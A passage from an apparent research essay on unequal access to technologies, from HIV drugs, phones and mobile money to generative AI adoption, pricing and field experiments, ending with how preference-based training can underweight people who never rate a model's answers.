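Timing can still matter in medicine, even now that lags are down to a few years. Comin and Mestieri include three medical procedures (kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery), which took between 13 and 19 years on average to arrive. Most of the countries in their data for these procedures use them nearly as intensively as the West. But they have usable estimates for only 24 countries for kidney transplants, 19 for liver transplants and 16 for heart surgery, and countries where most patients go without heart surgery probably don't keep long records of it.

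From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one for patients in rich countries, at more than $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 a year, and large treatment programs in Africa followed over the next few years, mostly with foreign money. Millions of Africans died of AIDS during this delay of seven or eight years. Of the 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data, only the internet had a shorter average lag.

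People who get a telephone decades late have lost a lot but can still use it, whereas patients who died in 1999 gained nothing from drugs that were cheap by 2004. The argument for putting alignment first depends on the harm from late access being reversible, and the harm to these patients was not.

The years that poorer countries waited for HIV drugs didn't make the drugs safer, since doctors in rich countries were already prescribing them. Putting safety before access would have justified withholding the drugs until trials showed that they worked, but not the years of delay after that. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because one person's HIV drugs don't endanger anyone else, whereas a powerful AI model might if someone misused it.

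## How earlier technologies divided people by income and skill

A technology can spread through a whole country and still leave many people no better off. Economists and sociologists have long disagreed about whether a technology open to everyone helps people with less money and schooling catch up. Optimists point out that poor people often have the worst alternatives to a new technology. A fisherman who doesn't know the price in the next town may gain more from a phone call than a merchant who already pays someone to find out. Pessimists reply that richer and better educated people get new tools earlier and do more with them, and that everyone else may lose the older services they relied on.

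The argument for putting alignment first holds only if the optimists are mostly right that access to AI will spread and will benefit the people who get it. There are good studies on both sides of that question.

### Early adopters and falling prices

In 1958, the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described what he called a treadmill, in which farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to stay where they are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two farmers each grow 100 bushels of grain for $80 and sell them for $1 a bushel, making $20. One then buys a better seed and grows 120 bushels for $85. His profit rises to $35, because too few farmers have the seed to affect the price. Once most farmers have it, grain is plentiful and the price falls to 85 cents. He now makes $17, slightly less than he did at the start, and the farmer with the old seed makes $5.

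Rice in Indonesia seems to fit. *Linking genetic gains to food security outcomes* models the Indonesian market with and without the higher yields from the International Rice Research Institute's breeding program. Without the program, average yields would be 8.1 percent lower, but farmers would receive $1,038 a ton instead of $926. On those figures, a farmer who got the average improvement in yield takes in about 3 percent less per hectare than if the program had never existed, and a farmer who got no improvement takes in about 11 percent less. (Farmers who eat most of their own rice lose much less from a low price.)

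Farmers with more money are more likely to get better seed first. India's Green Revolution introduced high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s. Farmers needed fertilizer and pesticide as well as seed, and had to buy most of this with cash or credit. *Beer, barley, livestock, milk* reports that high-yielding wheat needed at least 15 acres to be viable. The government made some effort to help small farmers, but wealthier upper-caste farmers still got a disproportionate share of the benefits.

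Many poor people, however, buy more food than they sell. *The role of food preferences in determining diet quality for Tanzanian consumers* cites an estimate that real food prices for poor consumers in developing countries were 36 to 66 percent lower than they would have been without the Green Revolution. Lower prices could help a landless laborer a great deal, but they hurt small farmers who had grain to sell. The Green Revolution was relatively limited in Africa, as *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* notes, so African farmers competing with imported grain could face lower prices without getting higher yields.

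Adopting a technology early isn't always an advantage. American farmers took up hybrid corn in the 1930s, and the economist Zvi Griliches made it the standard example of how innovations spread. His *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) attributes regional differences in adoption mainly to how profitable the seed was in each region. Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* gives more weight to a promotional campaign by the Department of Agriculture. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, had founded the most prominent hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it.

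According to *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, early hybrid corn wasn't worth buying in a normal year, but it survived drought better, which farmers noticed in 1936. Seed companies spent the income from the next two years' sales on research, which produced varieties that yielded much more in normal years too. Early customers had paid to develop the better seed that late adopters bought. Today's paying AI customers may likewise be funding the cheaper models that reach other people later.

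### The same connection, different wages

Even if everyone gets a technology at about the same time, some people may have more use for it. Norway's government wanted to bring broadband to the whole country, but limited funds meant it had to work in stages, so municipalities got coverage in different years. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used the rollout between 2001 and 2007 as a natural experiment, comparing wage changes in places where coverage grew sooner with those in places where it grew later. The comparison is fair as long as the order of the rollout had little to do with how wages would have changed anyway.

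For every 10-percentage-point increase in broadband coverage, wages rose by roughly 0.2 percent for workers with a college education and fell slightly for workers without one. Going from no coverage to full coverage would therefore raise college-educated workers' wages by about 2 percent. Many firms in newly covered areas didn't adopt broadband, so the effect at firms that did was probably larger.

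Akerman and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work people did. Broadband made people better at analysis and problem solving, which graduates do more of, and replaced some routine work. For example, an engineer could look up a supplier's specifications in a minute, which left less work for the clerk who used to request them by post.

This result counts against the view that equal access is enough. The Norwegian state paid to bring broadband to remote districts as well as cities, and most of the workers who lost out had at least ten years of schooling. The result may not apply to AI, which in several experiments has helped the least skilled workers most.

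### Physical access, skills, use and outcomes

Jan van Dijk, a Dutch scholar of communication, has argued for decades that counting who has a connection isn't enough. In *The Deepening Divide* (2005) and later work, he distinguishes physical access to a device and a network from the skills to operate them, and both from what people do online. Researchers often describe three levels of the digital divide: first, differences in physical access; second, differences in skills and use; and third, differences in outcomes, such as whether people get a job, a lower price or more of a say in decisions.

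Spending more time online doesn't guarantee using the internet in more beneficial ways. Van Deursen and van Dijk (2014), in *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage*, surveyed people in the Netherlands when nearly everyone there was already online. People with less education spent more of their free time on the internet than those with more education, but were less likely to use it for things that might advance their careers. Researchers who measured only hours online would have concluded that the divide had reversed.

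*Mobile money, and the welfare of women and youths in fragile states* (Nanziri, Mwale and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between access and use among 900 households in Mozambique. Mobile money improved welfare, but the gains came from active use rather than merely having an account.

Outcomes also depend on other people. If the farmer in Burkina Faso had a phone and checked sorghum prices every morning, she would have physical access, skills and use. But if she owed the trader money and he insisted on buying her crop in return, she would still have to take his price.

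### When services move to the new technology

People who don't use a new technology can also lose something they already had. If a bank branch costs $100,000 a year to run and has 1,000 customers, it costs $100 per customer. If 800 of them switch to an app, the cost rises to $500 for each of the 200 who remain. The bank then has a reason to raise its fees or close the branch, even though those 200 customers need it as much as before.

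The consumer organization Which? has counted more than 6,000 bank branch closures in Britain since 2015. Banking apps are one reason for the closures, and customers who can't use them now have to travel further or let a relative do their banking, which often means sharing a password. In 2023 Parliament gave the financial regulator powers to protect access to cash.

Governments have the same incentive to save money. Britain designed Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, around online claims. In a 2018 survey by the department that runs it, 54 percent of claimants managed to register online without help, but the survey didn't include anyone who gave up before making a claim.

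These figures show that people had trouble, but not how much they lost. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) gives a better idea, using a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The experiment tested a new rule that required people collecting subsidized food to prove their identity with a fingerprint check tied to their national ID number. At the start, 23 percent of beneficiaries hadn't linked an ID number to the program, and the rule cut the value of the food these people received by about 10 percent. The rule was meant to stop theft, but on its own it didn't, and it made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household.

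These people hadn't become any less entitled to food. They lost some of it because the program now required something they didn't have.

Neighbors, like banks and governments, can withdraw help. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion*, a review of 28 randomized evaluations, describes a program that encouraged vulnerable women in Kenya to save through mobile banking. The women became more financially secure, but informal sharing of money in their communities declined. This may have left relatives and friends who had depended on it more exposed in an emergency.

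### Phones in Kerala's fish markets

On the morning of January 14, 1997, eleven fishermen landed their sardines at Badagara, on the coast of Kerala, India, found no buyers and dumped the fish in the sea. At two other beaches within 15 kilometers, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish, and sardines were selling for almost 10 rupees a kilogram. A fisherman with an average catch could have made up to 3,400 rupees more, then about $94, by sailing to one of those beaches.

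In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) shows what fishermen lost by not knowing prices along the coast. They could visit only one market a day, so they almost always sold at their home beach. His team surveyed 300 fishing boats every week for almost five years. Mobile phone coverage reached three stretches of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, so he could compare beaches that had coverage with beaches that did not yet have it.

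Once fishermen had phones, they called several buyers from the sea before deciding where to land. Before phone coverage arrived, prices at two beaches in the same region differed by more than the cost of sailing between them in 54 to 60 percent of cases. Afterwards, this fell to 3 to 8 percent. Fishermen wasted 5 to 8 percent of their daily catch before coverage and none afterwards.

Mostly the larger boats got phones, and their profits rose by an average of 184 rupees a day, enough to pay for a phone in less than two months. But boats without phones also gained 97 rupees a day. When the local catch was large, boats with phones sailed elsewhere, so boats without them no longer had days when nobody would buy their fish. Shoppers paid almost 4 percent less for sardines, a very small saving relative to their total spending.

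This is probably the best evidence that people can benefit from a technology they don't have. The small fishermen gained even though nobody designed the phones or the network to protect them.

Boats with phones gained 87 rupees a day more than boats without them, so the difference in profits grew, at least in rupees. The larger boats caught more fish to begin with, so the gap may not have grown in percentage terms. Jensen also points out that some shoppers may have lost, because the days when sardines were very cheap no longer came. The poorest shoppers had the most reason to wait for those days.

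For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) conducted 80 interviews on the same coast in 2012. They accept that phones made the markets more efficient, but think this happened because fishermen in north Kerala were unusually free to choose their buyers. In some fisheries, a fisherman who borrows money from a buyer must always sell to him, so learning that someone else pays more does the fisherman little good. In north Kerala, societies run by fishermen and others run by the government had weakened the buyers' hold by investing in equipment and organizing auctions.

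Jensen also mentioned this condition and said fishermen reported no such restrictions. Srinivasan and Burrell add the history that explains why. They worry that people who leave out this history will expect a price information service to work anywhere, and they note that Jensen's study helped inspire such services around the world.

### Mobile money in Kenya

Mobile money lets people keep money on a basic phone and send it by text message. Kenya's largest service, M-PESA, began in 2007. Customers deposit and withdraw cash through human agents, many of them shopkeepers. By about 2015, Kenya had 110,000 of these agents, compared with 2,700 cash machines.

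In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack compared households' circumstances in 2014 according to how many new M-PESA agents had opened within a kilometer of them between 2008 and 2010. Comparing M-PESA users with non-users could be misleading, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Households' earlier circumstances didn't predict where the new agents opened, which makes the study's comparison more convincing.

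Suri and Jack estimate that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of households in Kenya, out of extreme poverty. Households headed by women gained the most. Those that went from no nearby agents to six consumed about 18.5 percent more per person than those where the number of agents did not change. They also estimate that 185,000 women took up business or retail as their main occupation. The results for households headed by men were weaker, and by one measure their consumption grew slightly more slowly where agents spread.

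The gains came partly because relatives could send help quickly after an illness or a bad harvest. J-PAL reports that when income suddenly fell, households without M-PESA cut their consumption by 7 percent, while households with it didn't have to cut theirs. Unlike the phones in Kerala, M-PESA protected only the people who had access to it.

The survey lost 35 percent of its households outside Nairobi over six years, but the main results on poverty held up when Suri and Jack adjusted for this. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere raise a more serious objection in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development*. They argue that if thousands of women open small shops while their neighbors have no extra money to spend, the new shops will take customers from the old ones, and many will fail. They cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46 percent of small businesses closed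 within a year of opening. They also blame M-PESA for making it easier to borrow and gamble.

Suri and Jack's figures already reflect some of this, because their survey included households that didn't use M-PESA. A shopkeeper who lost customers to a new shop next door would bring down the average for places with many agents. But if she lived a few kilometers away, where few agents had opened, her loss would bring down the average for those places instead and make M-PESA look better than it was. To find out how often this happened, researchers would have to follow traders who were already in business when M-PESA arrived.

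### What separated the cases

Comparing fish markets with Norwegian offices can't show which difference mattered, because they differ in so many ways. Studies of the same technology in different places are more useful, and there are several of mobile money.

VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023) describes an experiment in northern Uganda in which researchers randomly chose which of 658 small rural areas were meant to get new mobile money agents. People in the chosen areas didn't use mobile money or save more than people in the other areas. Only 28 percent of households owned a phone, compared with 69 percent in earlier Kenyan research, and only 15 percent received money from relatives. When asked why they didn't use the service, 44 percent said they didn't have enough money. Only about a third of the chosen areas actually got an agent, which made the experiment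 weaker than planned.

In addition to a mobile money agent, people in rural Mozambique got a community play and a meeting that demonstrated the service, as well as payments for opening an account. J-PAL reports that household spending rose by 35 percent in the first year. In Bangladesh, after researchers trained migrant workers and their families to use mobile banking, the migrants sent home 30 percent more, but their health suffered as they worked longer hours to send the money.

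These comparisons suggest that the poorest people often need help before a cheap technology does much for them. A low price still matters. A phone soon paid for itself on a fishing boat, whereas an Indian farmer with 3 acres couldn't have grown the new wheat profitably even with a loan for the first season. But people in northern Uganda also needed relatives with money to send them, which a low price can't provide.

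The technologies that helped poorer people most required little skill. Anyone who could make a phone call could ask the price of sardines, and a Kenyan who was unsure how to use M-PESA could get help from the agent. In Norway, the workers who gained from broadband had years of higher education, which other workers could not have gotten from a broadband subsidy.

M-PESA dominated its market while it was first spreading, so Kenyans didn't need a choice of providers to benefit. Banks began to compete with it after 2010, and Suri and Jack's estimates include any benefit from that competition. In Kerala, fishermen could profit from better information because fish buyers competed with each other. The farmer in Burkina Faso might likewise gain more from a second trader than from another phone or AI company.

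Governments were involved in nearly all these cases, including M-PESA, which grew out of a £1 million British grant to Vodafone, so public money alone explains little about who gained. In Norway, public money paid for the connection, and wages still diverged. In Kerala, public bodies had already helped fishermen get boats and sell at auction, so they were in a position to gain when phones arrived.

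The treatment of people without the technology differed most between Kerala and Jharkhand. In Kerala, fishermen without phones could still sell on their local beach, where they found more buyers than before. Families in Jharkhand without a linked ID number had no other way to collect their full ration. Keeping the old way open may not be enough if hardly anyone uses it and the cost per person climbs, as in the bank branch example, so somebody has to be willing to pay for it.

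A government moving a service online could test whether staffed offices are worth the expense. It could keep them open in half its districts, chosen at random, and a year later compare the share of entitled people getting the service in districts with and without offices. It would have to survey the general population, because its records wouldn't include people who had given up on getting the service.

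## How AI has spread and who gains from using it

AI reached almost every country within 16 months of OpenAI launching ChatGPT. By the end of March 2024, the World Bank counted users in 209 countries. Telephones took decades to spread that far.

People disagree about how AI will spread from here. Optimists point out that it runs on phones and computers people already own, is often free, and can explain how to use it. Pessimists expect it to follow the pattern Comin and Mestieri found in the last century's technologies, which reached poor countries sooner and sooner but were used much less there. Both sides can cite the same figures because they measure the gap differently.

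### A wider gap and a steady ratio

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put this share at 24.7 percent in the Global North (broadly, the rich industrial countries) and 14.1 percent in the Global South in late 2025. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gave 27.5 and 15.4 percent. For the second quarter of 2026, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 28.8 and 16.2 percent.

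| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Use rose by about a quarter in both groups over the year. The gap between them therefore grew in percentage points, which Microsoft calls a widening divide, but the ratio hardly changed.

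The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. The ten largest percentage-point increases in late 2025 were all in high-income economies. But Thailand, Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia were among the 15 countries with the fastest percentage growth since early 2025, with increases of 25 to 36 percent.

A widening gap in percentage points doesn't show that the South will stay behind. Suppose use doubles every year in two countries, and one of them started two years later. When the leader reaches 4 percent, the follower is at 1 percent, a gap of 3 points. A year later they are at 8 and 2 percent, a gap of 6 points. The gap keeps growing until use in the leading country levels off, even if the follower eventually catches up. The ratio doesn't show where the South is heading yet either, because it would stay constant both in this example and if the South were heading for a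 permanently lower level. If the South keeps climbing once growth in the North slows, the optimists are right. If it levels off at a little over half the North's share, AI will have repeated the earlier pattern.

At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would take about two years to reach the level of AI use the North had in early 2025. Microsoft's averages still imply that roughly two in three AI users live in the South, because about four-fifths of the world's working-age people do.

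### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft can't observe most people's use of AI, so it estimates how many people use it. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Microsoft takes data from people who use Windows on a computer or tablet and agree to share it, and finds the share who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many people have such a device, then scales the result up to account for phones. The last step assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web traffic.

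Some of these steps probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The formula never lets the adjustment for device ownership fall below 0.1, however few devices a country has. Suppose a country has 2 computers for every 100 working-age people, and a fifth of their owners use AI. Then 0.4 percent of working-age people use AI on a computer, but the formula would give 2 percent. Misra and colleagues added the minimum because estimates for such countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. Microsoft may therefore overstate AI use in the poorest countries, where accurate figures matter most to this dispute.

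The adjustment for phones could have a similar effect. In a poor country, someone who owns a computer is likely to be richer and better educated than someone who owns only a phone, and therefore more likely to use AI. In parts of Europe, meanwhile, many people refuse to share their data, so Microsoft blends the figures for those countries with the global average. This lowers the estimate for any of them with above-average AI use.

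Other weaknesses could push the figures either way. Microsoft has limited data from Russia, Iran and parts of China, and combines Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five of their neighbors into a single region. The trend is more reliable than the level, because a consistent method should repeat much the same errors each time. The true ratio between North and South is probably higher than 1.78.

### Middle-income countries took the lead and lost it

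Early ChatGPT traffic was the best evidence that AI might break the old pattern. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries such as India and Brazil overtook high-income countries in ChatGPT traffic within six months of its launch, and by March 2024 they accounted for half of it. But middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so their traffic per person was still much lower than in high-income countries.

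Middle-income countries had lost their lead by mid-2025, when the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) put their share of ChatGPT traffic at just over 40 percent. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, tracked visits to the 60 most popular generative AI sites and found that high-income countries' share rose from 55 percent to nearly 60 percent between April 2024 and April 2025. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the company that supplies the traffic data sometimes revises its past estimates.

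Low-income countries' share of visits doubled over the year, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Liu and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025. The share was 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group, 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and only 0.7 percent in the low-income group. Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. Together, these estimates suggest that about one person in 500 in those countries was using ChatGPT.

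These gaps are much wider than Microsoft's, partly because Liu and colleagues measured something else. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, which lowers the figure for upper-middle-income countries, and web traffic misses much of what people do in phone apps. But across all 60 sites, the average internet user in a high-income country still made 1.9 visits a month, compared with 0.5 or less in the other groups and 0.08 in low-income countries. The undercount of app use would have to be enormous to explain the more than twentyfold difference between high-income and low-income countries.

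People who use AI seem to visit AI sites about as often in poorer countries as in richer ones. Dividing the visits by the share of people who use ChatGPT gives roughly eight visits a month per user in high-income countries and eight or nine in middle-income ones. This calculation is rough because the visits cover all 60 sites, while the share of users covers only ChatGPT. But Liu and colleagues also conclude that countries differ mainly in how many people use AI at all.

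Studies disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up in their use of AI. One study of web traffic found that the number of ChatGPT users grew by 43 percent in high-income countries, 42 percent in upper-middle-income countries and 37 percent in lower-middle-income countries. A World Bank review of work by Chatterji and colleagues reports that adoption grew relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries. Chatterji's team had access to OpenAI's own records, which should capture app use better than web traffic does. OpenAI could help settle the question by regularly publishing user counts by country, with free and paid accounts separated. Researchers would still need to survey random samples of whole populations, because no company's records include people who have never used its product.

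### Basic and advanced uses

A programmer who runs AI agents all day and a student who asks one question a week each count as one user. Data on what people do with AI suggest that advanced use has spread less widely than simple use.

eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, republished a World Bank analysis of which occupations people's use of Claude corresponds to. In middle-income countries, 48 percent of use related to information technology jobs and 24 percent to teaching. Those two fields made up nearly three-quarters of use, compared with a little over half in high-income countries, where use was spread across more professions. Claude is popular with programmers everywhere, so use of other models may be less concentrated.

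The share for teaching is a hopeful sign for people who don't use AI, because a teacher who prepares better lessons with Claude may help 40 pupils who have never heard of it. The World Bank finds that AI tutoring programs have improved learning in several countries. There is much less evidence in health care, where only 0.2 percent of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

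Companies show a similar divide between basic and advanced use. In October 2026, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reported that 23 percent of formal firms in India used some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and that the gap was wider for advanced applications. Small and large firms differ in the same way. Companies that were productive and innovative before AI arrived are also more likely to adopt it.

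Using less AI can spare a country some disruption. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced many more jobs in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But people can also lose work to AI that others use. If a British insurer replaces its call center in Manila with an AI system, the workers there are affected non-users of that system, even if they often use ChatGPT at home. The World Bank warns that this kind of displacement could prevent many developing countries from building up good office jobs before they become rich.

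### What AI needs in order to be useful

Much of the gap between North and South comes from unequal access to the older technologies that AI depends on. Microsoft's figures for early 2026 show the gap growing at each step.

| Share of people who | North (%) | South (%) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Have electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 | 1.10 |
| Use the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 | 1.37 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 | 1.45 |
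| Use AI | 27.5 | 15.4 | 1.79 |

Assuming that only people with basic digital skills can use AI, about 39 percent of them use it in the North and 32 percent in the South. That is a ratio of only 1.23, so the earlier steps would account for most of the gap in AI use. This probably overstates their effect. Countries where more people have digital skills also tend to be richer, which could raise AI use for other reasons. Microsoft estimates AI use partly from the number of computers in each country, so some of the link between digital skills and AI use comes from the method.

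Economists use the term "complements" for the things a technology needs to be useful. Besides electricity, the World Bank lists internet connections, computing power, skills, and data and applications that suit local conditions. These can be missing even where AI itself is free. The Bank reports that Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-center capacity, and that about 900 million people there are offline. It says the technology itself is no longer the main bottleneck.

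People can use computers abroad over the internet, so not every country has to build its own data centers. The World Bank advises the least prepared countries to rely mostly on foreign cloud services, concentrate on electricity, internet connections, devices and basic skills, and collect local data. This should get useful services to people sooner, but it leaves these countries dependent on suppliers who could raise prices or withdraw.

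Internet access would help people only if they also had a reason to use AI. The World Bank finds that companies that haven't adopted AI most often cite high costs and a lack of knowledge. The farmer in Burkina Faso lacks even a smartphone, and many existing services would work poorly in her language if she had one.

### Falling prices and a moving frontier

The cost of using AI has fallen faster than that of any other major technology. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

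Suppose a trading company can spend $130 a month on AI and a farmers' cooperative can spend $10. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the cooperative will be able to buy a year from now what the company buys today. Someone with 1/169 of the company's budget would have to wait two years, by which time prices would have fallen 169-fold (13 × 13).

Income per person in the United States is roughly 85 times that in Burkina Faso. If people in both countries spent the same share of their income on AI, people in Burkina Faso would get each level of AI ability about 21 months after Americans did.

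That delay may be tolerable for a task that needs a fixed level of ability. Once the farmer can afford a system that is good at identifying crop diseases from photographs, it doesn't matter much to her that a laboratory in California has a better one.

But falling prices don't bring her any closer to the frontier. When she can afford today's best system, the trader will be able to afford a newer one, and she will still be 21 months behind. If progress speeds up, 21 months will be a larger gap in ability than it is now. Cheap AI therefore supports the argument for putting alignment first if what matters is whether she can do particular things. It does little to answer people who worry about unequal agents, because they care how her agent compares with the trader's. Lower prices also don't give her access to a company's best model when the company withholds it from the public.

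Most people buy a subscription or use a free version, and subscription prices haven't fallen 13-fold a year. Companies have tended to offer better models at the same price. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in 2023 and the more powerful ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month in 2024.

| Plan | Cost per year | Share of average US income | Share of average income in Burkina Faso |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
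| Plus, at $20 a month | $240 | 0.3% | about 25% |
| Pro, at $200 a month | $2,400 | 3% | about 240% |

These shares are based on income per person of about $85,000 in the United States and $1,000 in Burkina Faso. Most farmers in Burkina Faso earn less than that average, so nearly all of them can't afford even the cheaper plan, and a Pro subscription would cost more than two years' average income. Phones and mobile data don't get cheaper nearly as fast as AI does, so for a farmer with a good free AI service, the phone might be by far the largest expense.

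Free services seem to attract people who would otherwise go without. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model in early 2025, with a free chatbot and weights that anyone could download. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Price can't be the only reason, because DeepSeek and the telecoms company Huawei promoted the service there. Poorer countries also can't count on such releases continuing, because the World Bank finds that openly released models have made up a shrinking share of notable new models since 2020.

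### A call center and Kenyan businesses

Even if everyone had the same AI, some people would gain more from it than others. Two field experiments on this reached nearly opposite results.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers, many of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't have it yet.

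Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved the most, by roughly a third. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The company had trained the assistant on earlier conversations, including those of its best workers, so it may have passed their methods on to beginners.

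Otis and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's frontier model. The researchers compared these owners' sales and profits with those of a randomly chosen group who didn't get the adviser.

In one study, AI advice had no detectable effect on business owners' results on average. But owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while struggling owners did about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

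This makes judgment a plausible explanation for the two results. A support worker sees one suggested reply to a common problem and soon learns from the customer whether it worked. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales might be told to advertise, cut prices or stock new goods. She has to judge which of these suits her shop, because cutting prices could bring in customers for a shop with healthy margins but ruin one that barely covers its costs. She may not find out for months whether she chose well.

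Another difference is that the company's assistant had learned from people who had solved the same problems for the same customers, while GPT-4 had no comparable record of successful shops in Kenya. A struggling business might also lack the cash to follow good advice. The support workers' employer provided computers, electricity and training, so nobody in that study lacked what they needed to use AI.

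The Kenyan result might be different with newer models. An AI agent that could read a shop's accounts and test a price cut on one product for a week would leave less to the owner's judgment, but it couldn't supply the money to buy stock. The experiment also provides little evidence about people who don't run a business, or about farmers whose main problem is that buyers have more information than they do.

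A larger experiment in Kenya could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly give some owners a general AI adviser and others one trained on the decisions of successful local businesses. Half the owners in each group would also receive a small grant. If struggling owners gained only with the local adviser, training the AI better could help them a lot, but if they gained only with the grant, improving the AI wouldn't help much. The researchers would also have to follow nearby shops without an adviser, because a business that raises its sales by 15 percent may be taking customers from the shop next door.

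## Whose judgements and languages shape AI models

A chatbot can be free and work on any phone but still give advice that suits someone other than its user. Developers train their models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, known as human feedback. The farmer in Burkina Faso has never given such feedback, and neither have most people who don't use AI.

Critics argue that a model trained to please its raters and users will serve them and overlook everyone else. Defenders reply that raters can care about other people, that models learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone rates their answers, and that developers can write rules to protect outsiders.

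### How ratings become a score

In the standard method, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model until it writes answers that score highly.

The scores come from a formula that links them to people's choices:

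share of people preferring A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Training sets the scores to fit all the raters' comparisons as closely as possible. For example, if 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit puts A's score about 1.4 above B's. Someone who has made no comparisons has no effect on the scores, however much the finished model affects her life.

A farmer who doesn't rate a model's answers may still benefit from other people's concern. A rater might mark down an answer that helps a trader cheat farmers, and the company developing the model might tell raters to do so. But her interests then count only as far as the raters notice and understand them.

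User feedback has a similar gap. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that early chatbot users in Africa and Asia wrote in English more often than expected from the general population's command of the language. A company that relied on those conversations would learn less about people who speak only Hausa or Mooré.

### A mild majority and a badly harmed minority

Even people who give ratings can count for less than they should. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters disagree, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers.

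They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Suppose there are 80 richer students and 20 poorer ones, and the chatbot can give one of three answers. The benefits in this table are invented.

| Answer | Benefit to each richer student | Benefit to each poorer student | Average benefit | Average share preferring it |
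|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves out the grant | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% |
| Mentions it at the end | 9 | 40 | 15.2 | 50% |
| Opens with it | 5 | 50 | 14.0 | 20% |

Leaving out the grant gets the highest score, although it has the lowest average benefit. Compared with mentioning it at the end, leaving it out spares each richer student one point of annoyance but leaves each poorer student 40 points worse off. The result would be the same if they were 4,000 points worse off, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

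The method goes wrong when one group has much more at stake than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that its scores do rank answers by average benefit if people's disagreements are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. They also prove that no method based only on people's choices can always recover the average benefit.

Developers could ask raters how strongly they feel, but raters could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range alerts the developer to disagreement. When they tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it.

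But suppose the poorer students have no computers and rely on a school counselor who asks the chatbot on their behalf. If only the richer students rate its answers, the answers that leave out the grant win every comparison, and the ratings no longer contain any disagreement for the method to detect.

### Whose opinions models reflect

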